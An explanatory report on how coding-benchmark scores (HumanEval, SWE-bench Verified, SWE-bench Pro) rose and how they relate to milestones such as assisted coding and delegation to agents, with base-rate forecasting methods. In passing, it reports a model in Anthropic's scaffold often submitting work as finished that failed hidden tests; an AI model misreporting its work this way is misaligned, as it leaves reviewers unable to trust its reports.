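# How far coding-benchmark scores must rise before AI reaches a milestone in software engineering

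## Benchmarks, milestones and base rates: what the question asks

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for grading the answers. AI companies run their models on these benchmarks and publish the scores when they release a new model. Forecasters use the yearly rise in the best score to estimate how soon an AI agent will be able to do a programmer's job. Companies also use the scores to decide which tools to buy, as *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out. The scores also matter to OpenAI for safety, because tracking and forecasting coding ability is part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its own models (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

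Measuring a benchmark score, however carefully, shows how far it has risen but not how long AI will take to reach the milestone. Estimating that time requires looking at earlier cases to see how far scores had risen when past practical advances arrived, and how often a rise of the same size led to no such advance.

### What a score measures

A score, or pass rate, is the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that a system solves. A rise from 65% to 80% is an increase of 15 percentage points, but a 23% increase in the number of tasks solved.

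Unless otherwise stated, the system gets one attempt per task, and allowing more attempts can raise its score considerably. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark HumanEval and Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. The same model solved 70.2% when it had 100 attempts per problem and a problem counted as solved if any attempt worked. For example, if a model gets a problem right in 17% of independent attempts, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.83 to the tenth power, about 16%, so at least one succeeds about 84% of the time.

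HumanEval consists of 164 programming problems. Chen and colleagues wrote them by hand because the training data of Codex, the model they were testing, already contained solutions to many public exercises. Each problem gives the model the opening lines of a Python function (a small, named piece of program) and a description of what the function should do. One problem asks for the sum of all the odd numbers in even positions in a list. Its description includes examples, such as the list 5, 8, 7, 1, for which the answer is 12 because Python counts positions from zero, so 5 and 7 qualify. A correct solution takes one line. The grader runs an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and the function must pass all of them. Codex solved the odd-number problem in 17% of single attempts, and an easier one, adding 1 to every number in a list, in 90%.

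*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests something much closer to a programmer's daily work. Its tasks come from GitHub, the website where many programmers keep shared code. Users of a project report faults or ask for features there in "issues", and programmers answer with "pull requests", which propose changes to the code. From about 90,000 pull requests in 12 Python projects, the researchers kept 2,294 that each resolved an issue and included at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

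The model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the repair. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The model must return a patch, which is a list of edits to the existing code. The human programmers' patches changed 33 lines on average, so a large part of the task is finding which lines to change. The grader then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has never seen. One group checks the repair, and the other checks that everything else still works.

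One task comes from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. The issue complained that Sphinx did not properly format a section headed "Other Parameters" when the user had switched on a certain setting. Jimenez and colleagues gave the task to a model they had trained. Along with the issue, the model received only the files that the human patch had edited, so it did not have to search the codebase. It changed the right function, but made it behave as though the setting were always on. The patch failed a hidden test that ran Sphinx with the setting off. HumanEval could not have exposed this mistake, because its functions have no surrounding program to break.

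Some SWE-bench tasks are simpler. In one from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the fix swaps a single symbol in two text patterns so that a username can no longer end in a line break. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen the tasks for fairness and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, the version most later scores refer to. The engineers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a person less than fifteen minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs. A high score is good evidence that an AI can make short repairs in well-kept Python projects, but weaker evidence that it can do other software engineering work.

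### Agents and scaffolds

A HumanEval problem needs one response from the model, but a SWE-bench task usually takes many steps, so developers use a coding agent, which is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it marks the task as done. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the instructions and tools, carries out the model's commands and returns the results for the next turn.

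Anthropic built a deliberately simple scaffold to run its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model on SWE-bench Verified. The scaffold gave the model an instruction, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each run ended when the model submitted its work as finished or filled its context window. In one successful run, the model looked through the project, wrote a short script that reproduced the bug, changed the source code and ran the script again, in 12 steps. Other runs took more than a hundred steps. The model also quite often submitted work as finished that failed the hidden tests.

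A score therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares public results for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model scored 58.0% with one scaffold and 79.8% with another. This gap of almost 22 points is wider than the fifteen points that a forecaster might read as a year of progress. The results are leaderboard entries from rival teams, not a controlled comparison, so the gap reflects how hard each team worked on its scaffold. But scores from a single evaluator can also shift when its setup changes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records that scores rose significantly in February 2026, after Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and limits on text length.

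Published benchmark scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model. This is only partly a defect when forecasting practical ability, since programmers use models inside scaffolds too. But a score can rise without the underlying model becoming more capable.

### Four milestones

In this report, a milestone is a practical ability defined precisely enough that people can argue about the year it arrived. "AI that can program" is too vague to date in this way. Four milestones are enough to cover the subject.

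| Milestone | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted coding | Offers useful suggestions while a person writes the program | Write the program and pick which suggestions to keep |
| Supervised delegation | Does whole tasks as an agent | Set the tasks and review each result |
| Unsupervised delegation | Does whole tasks whose results go into routine use | Set goals and design checks, without reviewing each result |
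| Full coding automation | Does all the coding work of a leading software or AI organisation at least as well as its staff | No coding for which the organisation needs them |

The rows differ in how much a person has to do, and benchmarks match these levels only loosely. HumanEval problems resemble assisted coding, since the model turns a description into a few lines of code. SWE-bench tasks resemble supervised delegation, with hidden tests in place of the reviewer. The tests are an imperfect substitute. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked project maintainers to review patches that had passed the tests, they found many unfit to merge. Neither benchmark has an equivalent of unsupervised delegation. A benchmark checks every answer, and a wrong one lowers the score by a fraction of a point, but when nobody checks, the wrong answer goes into the product. An agent with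 an 80% pass rate may therefore be very useful to someone who reviews its work but useless to someone who can't tell which fifth of it is bad.

Practitioners draw similar lines. Willison (2026), in *The Five Levels*, describes a scheme by Dan Shapiro that runs from "spicy autocomplete", through stages in which a person reviews everything the AI writes, to a "dark factory" that turns specifications into software without anyone reading the code. Willison had spoken to one such team, a very small one with some very experienced members, who never looked at AI-written code and focused on building systems to prove that the software worked. That team had therefore reached unsupervised delegation by January 2026. For the industry to reach it, more than a handful of teams would have to work this way, because the definition requires delegation to be "routine". Forecasters have to choose how many more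 teams are needed and state that choice openly.

The forecasting literature includes milestones closely related to full coding automation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tries to predict, among other things, when one of them, the "Automated Coder", will arrive.

### Dating a milestone

A product release is the easiest milestone to date, but also the most lenient, because a company can sell a tool before it is much help. Wide adoption is a stricter sign, but it depends on price and habit as well as ability, and measures of it vary with what is counted. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reviews results from Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who estimated that autonomous agents raised the number of code changes recorded by GitHub developers by 180%, while the number of software releases rose by only 30%.

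Controlled experiments provide more direct evidence. Researchers randomly assign work to be done with or without AI and compare the results. The findings apply to the tools and people in the trial, and the tools have usually changed by the time the findings appear. Expert judgement avoids this delay and can address future milestones, but it rests on impressions.

The remaining method uses task length at a fixed reliability. METR sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length, called the model's time horizon, at which a model succeeds half the time (or, more strictly, 80% of the time). Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* puts the early 50% time horizons at about five minutes for GPT-4 and about fifty minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Forecasters like that the scale is continuous, but somebody must still decide which length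 corresponds to which milestone. The developer of METR's timelines model suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle one of the model's important parameters, and thinks that even rough estimates of "uplift", the speed-up AI gives its users, would determine that parameter better.

The date for assisted coding depends heavily on how it is set. Going by product release, it is 2021, when Chen and colleagues reported that a version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as the programmer types. Experiments give mixed results. Bhati cites three randomised field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with AI assistance completed 26% more tasks. Bhati also cites a METR trial from early 2025, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They expected AI to make them faster, but it made them 19% slower.

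If assisted coding counts as real only when it speeds up experts on their own code, the milestone falls after early 2025, more than three years later than the 2021 release date. That standard is demanding, and the field experiments suggest that most programmers benefited under a looser one. Both standards are defensible, but they link the milestone to quite different scores. The 2021 date corresponds to a HumanEval score of about 29%. By 2025 the companies had moved on to reporting SWE-bench Verified.

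### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases, or how large a change preceded it. The reference class is the set of cases that the forecaster accepts as comparable. Forecasting this way owes much to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who liked to explain it with an embarrassing experience of his own.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a group he led in the 1970s that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, the members privately wrote down how long the rest would take, and their guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the group's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own guess had been as hopeful as the others, realised that about 40% of those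 teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The team took another eight years to finish the book, which was never used.

The group had reasoned from its own plan and its own progress so far, which Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called the inside view. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, which starts from what happened to others. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and does not offer it as proof of the method. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the case. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) attribute such errors to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past.

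In the textbook story, Kahneman's group extrapolated from two finished chapters, which were easier than the ones to come. Models also solve the easy tasks first. But while Kahneman's group failed to foresee delays, a forecaster who extends a line of benchmark scores may fail to foresee a jump. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

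The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure, which *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) describes. The planner chooses a class of similar past projects, establishes how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The procedure's first practical use was in British transport planning in 2004. The costs of rail projects had exceeded their forecasts by 44.7% on average, so a planner with an estimate of £1 billion for a new line should start from about £1.45 billion before considering the line's particular merits.

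To apply the same procedure to benchmarks, a forecaster must define a case by specifying a benchmark, the size of the rise, a waiting period, a milestone and a rule for dating it. The forecaster can then count, for example, how many past gains of at least fifteen points in a year were followed by a new milestone within the next year. Another option is to measure how many points the best score had gained by the time each milestone arrived. This is easier, but it leaves out every rise that no milestone followed, so it cannot yield a probability on its own.

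Flyvbjerg acknowledges two limits of the method. The reference class must be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for the cases to be comparable, a compromise that gets harder with new and unfamiliar technologies. The method may also miss outcomes that lie outside all precedent. This second limit is severe for full coding automation, which has no past instance. Assisted coding and supervised delegation have happened, though people can dispute when, and a base rate drawn from them can inform a forecast of full automation only by analogy.

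### Why the record is hard to use

Transport planners had hundreds of completed projects to draw on, while a forecaster of coding ability has only HumanEval, SWE-bench, a few successors and a handful of milestones. If a milestone came soon after two of three comparable rises in benchmark scores, the observed frequency would be 67%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the true frequency would run from 9% to 99%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the cases as independent when the same few companies, and often the same models, produced all of them.

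Coding benchmarks also don't stay useful for long. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the highest attainable score that it no longer separates one system from another. That highest score, the ceiling, is below 100% if some tasks are broken. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and, as Ganhotra notes, retired it eighteen months later, in February 2026. OpenAI cited faulty tests and contamination, which is the presence of tasks or their solutions in the models' training data. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) had introduced that benchmark, which was designed around tasks that may take a professional hours or days. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

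Each benchmark that replaces an older one starts a new scale, so scores on the two can't be compared directly. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 tasks from practising engineers, on which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra follows with 63.7%. These scores don't show a lack of progress since an earlier 67% on SWE-bench Verified, because Pigott selected tasks that current models found hard. The benchmark also gives partial credit, so 67.3% is not the share of tasks solved, and on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full marks in all five of its runs. Second Thoughts describes how these changes of scale leave forecasters with many short trend lines and no common scale on which to plot a long one.

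Milestones are also a weak basis for prediction because people tend to name them after they have been reached. The lowest rung of Shapiro's scheme, for example, is explicitly defined as the original GitHub Copilot, so nobody could have used that definition in 2020 to predict when the rung would be reached. A list of milestones drawn from successful products will also make rises in score look more likely to lead to milestones than they were, because it omits the rises that led to no product. A partial remedy is to settle the definitions and the dating rule first, then apply them to every large rise on record, including those after which programmers went on working much as before.

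## HumanEval: how scores rose and what became practical

HumanEval had the earliest large rise in scores on record. In July 2021 Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt, and by June 2024 the best models solved more than 90%. During those years AI help became an ordinary part of many programmers' work, a change that began while scores were still low.

Chen and colleagues compared the HumanEval problems to easy job-interview questions, and expected a strong student finishing an introductory computer science course to solve more of them than Codex did. On some problems, nearly all of Codex's attempts failed. For example, when given a function that scrambles text by rotating each group of three letters, it wrote a correct function to unscramble the text in only 0.5% of attempts.

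### How pass@k works

Researchers report HumanEval scores as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. The obvious way to measure this is to make k attempts at each problem and see whether any succeeds, but luck then has a large effect on the result. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts at each problem and worked out how often a random group of k of them would include a success. If n is the number of attempts and c is the number that passed, then

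pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of groups that contain only failures.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and two pass. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 for this problem is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Treating the 20% success rate as exact and computing 1 − 0.8⁵ would give 67%, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased and, with few attempts, too low on average. If the model fails all ten attempts at a second problem, its pass@5 there is zero, and its score over the two problems is their average, 39%.

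For a single attempt, the formula reduces to c/n, which is 20% for the first problem. Most published scores are single-attempt scores. They are also closest to what a code-completion tool does, because the tool has no hidden tests to help it pick the best of many attempts. Chen and colleagues compared ways of picking an attempt using Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on short standalone functions. Codex-S solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the hidden tests to choose among 100 attempts, and 44.5% when they chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability.

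Even pass@1 scores are not all calculated the same way. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the number of attempts per problem varies widely between models, and gives the example of StarCoder's developers, who used 200 attempts for open models and 20 for models behind a commercial interface. Other teams make a single attempt in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, so each one is worth about 0.6 percentage points.

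### From 29% to 92% in three years

The paper that introduced Codex reported a score of 28.8% for Codex and 37.7% for Codex-S. The gain of almost nine points came from training on material closer to the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports HumanEval scores of 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4 as of March 2023. It also lists 65.8% for CodeT, a method that researchers outside OpenAI had built around a GPT-3.5 model. Better use of GPT-3.5-generation models had therefore raised the score by nearly 18 points, almost as much as GPT-4 did.

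GPT-4's score depends on who measured it. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, recorded 88.4%, which is 21 points above OpenAI's figure. OpenAI had tested the base model, before the further training that turns it into a chat assistant, and this probably explains much of the gap. A forecaster who used OpenAI's figure as the earlier score and Liu and colleagues' as the later one would have mistaken the gap for a year's progress.

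Scores passed 90% in 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (dated 20 June 2024 in the *Claude 3 Model Card*) reports 92.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 90.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a difference of three problems.

The table lists the companies' own scores next to the tools of the time. The dates for the tools come from *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026).

| Score published | Model | HumanEval | What programmers could use |
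|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Codex | 28.8% | GitHub Copilot, in preview since June 2021 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 48.1% | Copilot, on general release since June 2022; ChatGPT, since November 2022 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 67.0% | Chat models; from 2023, editors such as Cursor with a chat model built in |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | The same kinds of tool, and the first coding agents |

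HumanEval scores rose by about 23 points a year from Codex to GPT-4, and by about 20 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's result before its training ended. On problems that smaller models solved at least occasionally, the average negative logarithm of the pass rate fell as a power law in the computing used for training. OpenAI fitted this curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing, set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. OpenAI could therefore predict the score fairly well, but it could not tell from the curve what programmers would be able to do with a model that reached that score.

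### Assisted coding arrived at a low score

GitHub opened Copilot to everyone in June 2022. In the five weeks before that, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested whether it made programmers faster. They hired 95 freelancers through Upwork and randomly gave 45 of them access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those who finished sooner earned more, up to $160. The researchers timed each programmer until their code first passed all twelve tests.

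Participants with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes for those without it (95% confidence interval: 21% to 89%). These averages cover only the people who finished, 35 in each group. The share who finished was about seven percentage points higher with Copilot, but chance could explain that difference.

The experiment is good evidence that Copilot helped with this task in 2022, but the task suited it. The "server" only had to read text and return other text according to written rules, without handling a network. Tests confirmed the result, so the task was much like a longer HumanEval problem. The researchers did not measure code quality, and they warn that results may differ for people collaborating on large projects. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. Later trials mostly found smaller gains, such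 as the 21% in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), which followed programmers inside a company.

Nobody published a HumanEval score for the exact version of Copilot in the experiment. It ran on a production model related to Codex, so Codex's 28.8% is a reasonable lower guide. *Discriminating Human-authored from ChatGPT-Generated Code Via Discernable Feature Analysis* (2023) cites a test of the products themselves in which ChatGPT scored 65.2% and a newer Copilot scored 46.3%, which serves as an upper guide. Judging by this experiment, assisted coding therefore arrived at a score between about 29% and 46%.

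A tool that fails on most attempts can still save time because the programmer can discard the failures. *How much does AI impact development speed?* cites usage data in which programmers accepted just over a fifth of Copilot's suggestions. Reading a bad suggestion takes a few seconds, while a good one saves typing and sometimes a search through documentation.

Completion tools with even lower scores had already found users. Michels and colleagues report that Kite, which completed Python code, had about 500,000 users on its free tier when it closed in November 2022. Its competitor Tabnine offered a free model that solved only 2.6% of HumanEval problems when Chen and colleagues tested it. These older tools mostly finished the line the programmer had begun, and could not write several lines of new logic. If finishing a line counts as a "useful suggestion", assisted coding arrived before HumanEval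 existed, when tools would have scored close to zero on it.

### High scores did not bring delegation

With ChatGPT and GPT-4, a programmer could describe a function in plain words and get the whole function back, often correct. The programmer still had to decide which functions the program needed, fit them together and find the bugs. GPT-4 was also much weaker on problems only somewhat harder than HumanEval's. OpenAI tested it on LeetCode, a website of practice problems for job interviews, and found that GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones.

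SWE-bench showed the gap more clearly. The table pairs the HumanEval scores that Liu and colleagues and Anthropic report with the SWE-bench scores that Jimenez and colleagues measured. The same model name may refer to slightly different versions in the two columns.

| Model | HumanEval | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 73.2% | 0.17% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.1% | 1.31% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.9% | 3.79% |

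Some of this failure came from the test's set-up. A simple search program chose which files each model saw, and it often missed the ones that mattered. The models also could not run any code or correct a first attempt. Jimenez and colleagues removed the search problem in a separate trial by showing each model only the lines that the human programmer had changed and fifteen lines on either side. This helped, but Claude 3 Opus, which could write five in six HumanEval functions, still made only 9.4% of the repairs.

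Agents that could run code did better, and their scores differed more than HumanEval scores did near the top of the scale. In an internal test described in Anthropic's addendum, models worked in a loop on real changes to open-source projects. Claude 3 Opus solved 38% of these tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64%, a gap of 26 points, compared with seven points on HumanEval.

Supervised delegation did come soon afterwards. Michels and colleagues date the shift to agents to 2024 and 2025. In May 2025, eleven months after the 92% score, OpenAI announced an agent that works on many tasks in parallel. The announcement, in a note on OpenAI's page for the paper by Chen and colleagues, reused the name Codex. GPT-4 had already scored 88.4% on HumanEval in 2023, when the best models solved about 2% of SWE-bench. Agents therefore became useful while HumanEval scores had only a few points left to rise,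 too few to time the change, so the eleven-month gap is not good evidence that delegation follows about a year after HumanEval passes 90%.

### Why the score stopped being informative

The main reason is the length of the tasks. In 2021, Chen and colleagues built task descriptions out of simple steps such as "convert the string to lowercase" and found that each added step cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three. At a factor of two, Codex would succeed on a six-step description only one thirty-second as often as on a one-step description. A person who can carry out two such steps in a row can carry out ten, so success on short functions is good evidence that a person can do longer work, but it was not good evidence for Codex. HumanEval had no long tasks, so it could not measure whether later models had overcome this weakness.

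HumanEval also had too few tests to catch some wrong answers. In one problem, the task is to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted them but then converted the result into a form that does not keep its order, and it still passed the benchmark's tests. To catch such mistakes, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, which generates extra tests. ChatGPT wrote about 30 varied inputs for each problem, and a program altered them to make about a thousand more. EvalPlus then compared the output of each model's code with that of a corrected reference solution. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per problem on average, compared with fewer than ten in the original.

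GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 28.9%, is a relative decrease for one model given 100 attempts. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on HumanEval+. Eighteen of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions were also wrong. One, meant to check dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets.

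HumanEval's limited tests distorted the level of the scores more than their rise. GPT-4 led ChatGPT by 15.2 points on the original tests and by 12.8 on the stricter ones. The stricter tests removed about a sixth of the gain, so most of it was real.

Contamination is harder to measure. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand, which kept them out of training data only until they were published. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how benchmark tasks reach training data through copied files, blog posts and teaching materials, and sometimes because a developer adds them to raise a score. OpenAI found text from 25% of the HumanEval problems in GPT-4's training data, but excluding those problems lowered its score only from 67.0% to 65.6%. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) found a larger drop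 for the open model StarCoderBase, from 30.5% to 22.6%, although its developers had already tried to filter the benchmark out.

Neither result shows how much contamination inflated the scores. OpenAI checked for matching strings of characters, so it could have missed copies with small changes. The StarCoderBase comparison may overstate the effect, since problems whose solutions appear often in public code are probably easier to begin with. Contamination could account for a few points of the rise from 29% to 92%, or more for some models, but hardly for most of it.

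HumanEval is no longer a useful test of the strongest models. Codesota's *HumanEval, measured honestly*, a page that tracks benchmark results, lists top scores above 95% and advises against using them to compare leading systems. HumanEval+ is still used in small experiments, such as the tests of prompt wording in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). To track the best coding models, AI companies turned to SWE-bench and later to agent benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench.

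## SWE-bench and its successors: how scores rose and what became practical

When SWE-bench was introduced in October 2023, the best model solved 2% of its tasks, although GPT-4 could already write most HumanEval functions. By June 2026, the leading score on SWE-bench Verified was 95%. Over the same period, agents that carry out whole programming tasks became tools that most professional programmers use every week. The two scores are not directly comparable, because they come from different sets of tasks and developers kept improving their scaffolds.

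### Three sets of tasks

| Benchmark | Date | Score | System | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2.0% | Claude 2 | One response, with files chosen by a search program |
| SWE-bench | March 2024 | 13.9% | Devin | Agent, on a random quarter of the tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | GPT-4o | Open-source scaffold |
| SWE-bench Verified | October 2024 | 49.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | Anthropic's simple scaffold |
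| SWE-bench Verified | December 2024 | 71.7% | o3 | OpenAI's own, before the model's release |
| SWE-bench Verified | November 2025 | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's own |
| SWE-bench Verified | April 2026 | 93.9% | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own, average of five trials |
| SWE-bench Verified | June 2026 | 95.0% | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's own |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 23.3% | GPT-5 | One attempt, same scaffold for every model |
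| SWE-bench Pro | April 2026 | 77.8% | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own, average of five trials |
| SWE-bench Pro | June 2026 | 80.3% | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's own |

Part of the early rise in scores came from a change of tasks. When OpenAI cut SWE-bench down to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the same model, GPT-4o, went from 16% to 33.2%. Plotting the two benchmarks as one line therefore overstates progress by about 17 points.

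Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose unevenly. The leading score gained 38 points in the four months to December 2024, and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, accounted for more than half of that gain. Over the next eleven months, the leading score gained only nine points. OpenAI noticed the slowdown and wondered whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. Then Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, two months after Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8%. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Claude Mythos system card preview* had assumed that scores would level off well below 100% and had not been sure that 93.9% was possible.

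Few of these figures come from matching set-ups. Digital Applied (2026) found that developers had supplied 99 of the 100 scores on a public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Developers also average their scores over different numbers of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 has a second published score of 81.4%, which differs from the first by less than a point. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* notes that this second score is an average of 25 trials with a modified prompt.

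The test set-up affects scores much more on SWE-bench Pro. Deng and colleagues ran every model through SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold, and GPT-5 came first with 23.3%. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports 80.3% for Claude Fable 5, a score from the developer's own testing. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compares the same models in two scaffolds. GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% of the tasks with a bare command line and 54.7% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. For GPT-5, the gap between the two scaffolds was about 25 points.

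SWE-agent is neither of those scaffolds, so the 25 points don't apply to it directly. But if it lowered GPT-5's score by half as much, better models accounted for about 45 points of the 57-point gain over eight months, and better scaffolds for the rest. Custom scaffolds don't always raise scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with the bare command line, three points more than Anthropic had reported.

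### When agents became useful for whole tasks

The next table sets practical events beside the leading score at the time.

| Event | Leading score | Milestone it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition announces Devin, March 2024 | 13.9% (SWE-bench) | Supervised delegation, if a product launch is enough |
| Anthropic previews Claude Code, February 2025 | 71.7% (Verified) | Supervised delegation, for early users |
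| A few programmers stop reading agents' code, winter 2025–26 | 80.9% (Verified) | Unsupervised delegation, in isolated cases |
| 90% of developers use agents weekly, mid-2026 | 95.0% (Verified) | Supervised delegation, by wide adoption |

Cognition, a start-up, presented Devin as an AI software engineer that could complete tasks alone. Its SWE-bench score was seven times Claude 2's. Devin went on general sale in December 2024, and three researchers at Answer.AI, Husain, Flath and Whitaker, spent a month giving it their own work. In *Thoughts on a Month with Devin* (2025), they reported 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 unclear results in 20 tasks. On one task, Devin spent more than a day attempting something the hosting service did not support. The researchers also could not tell in advance which tasks would work, so it was hard to save time by giving Devin only suitable ones. The sample is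 small and comes from one company, but it is a good reason not to date supervised delegation to Devin's launch.

Claude Code is a much stronger candidate for the milestone. It runs in the programmer's command line and returns a set of changes for the programmer to inspect. Anthropic released it as a preview together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 63.7% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released two Codex agents within the next three months.

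JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. JetBrains Research's *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 39% were using Claude Code at work, up from 18% in January, and that 68% used some coding agent every day. JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that, by the developers' own estimates, agents had written an average of about 47% of their work code in the previous month without human help, and 22% of developers put the agents' share above 80%. These estimates are rough, since respondents picked from ranges about twenty points wide and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%.

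Company records give a lower number. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard of work records from more than 700 software companies. Agents were responsible for 10.8% of merge requests (another name for pull requests) in March 2026. The two figures are compatible if most programmers run an agent on their own machine, check its work and submit the result under their own name.

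Other data suggest that agents changed the work more than completion tools had. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate that completion tools raised the number of recorded code changes by 40% and interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports data from the analytics company LinearB on 2.7 million pull requests. In the best-performing organisations, programmers merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's.

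The milestone of supervised delegation is therefore best dated to 2025. The leading score on SWE-bench Verified rose only nine points that year, from about 72% to 81%. Most of the rise since the benchmark's launch came before the agents that programmers adopted went on sale.

Supervised delegation only requires agents to do whole tasks that people then review, and many programmers were working that way well before March 2026. People can still reasonably argue for a later date. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers. Chen and Stratton found that companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more merge requests after adopting agents, but closed planned tasks and major features no faster. The average time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%. A forecaster who counts only finished work could therefore say that the milestone had not arrived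 by March 2026.

Michels and colleagues describe the programmer Peter Steinberger, who wrote in December 2025 about running around a hundred Codex agents on one codebase without stopping to read their code. Steinberger joined OpenAI two months later. The small team that Willison met worked in a similar way. These cases show that unsupervised delegation was possible when the leading score was about 81%, but they are little evidence of how well it would work for most companies.

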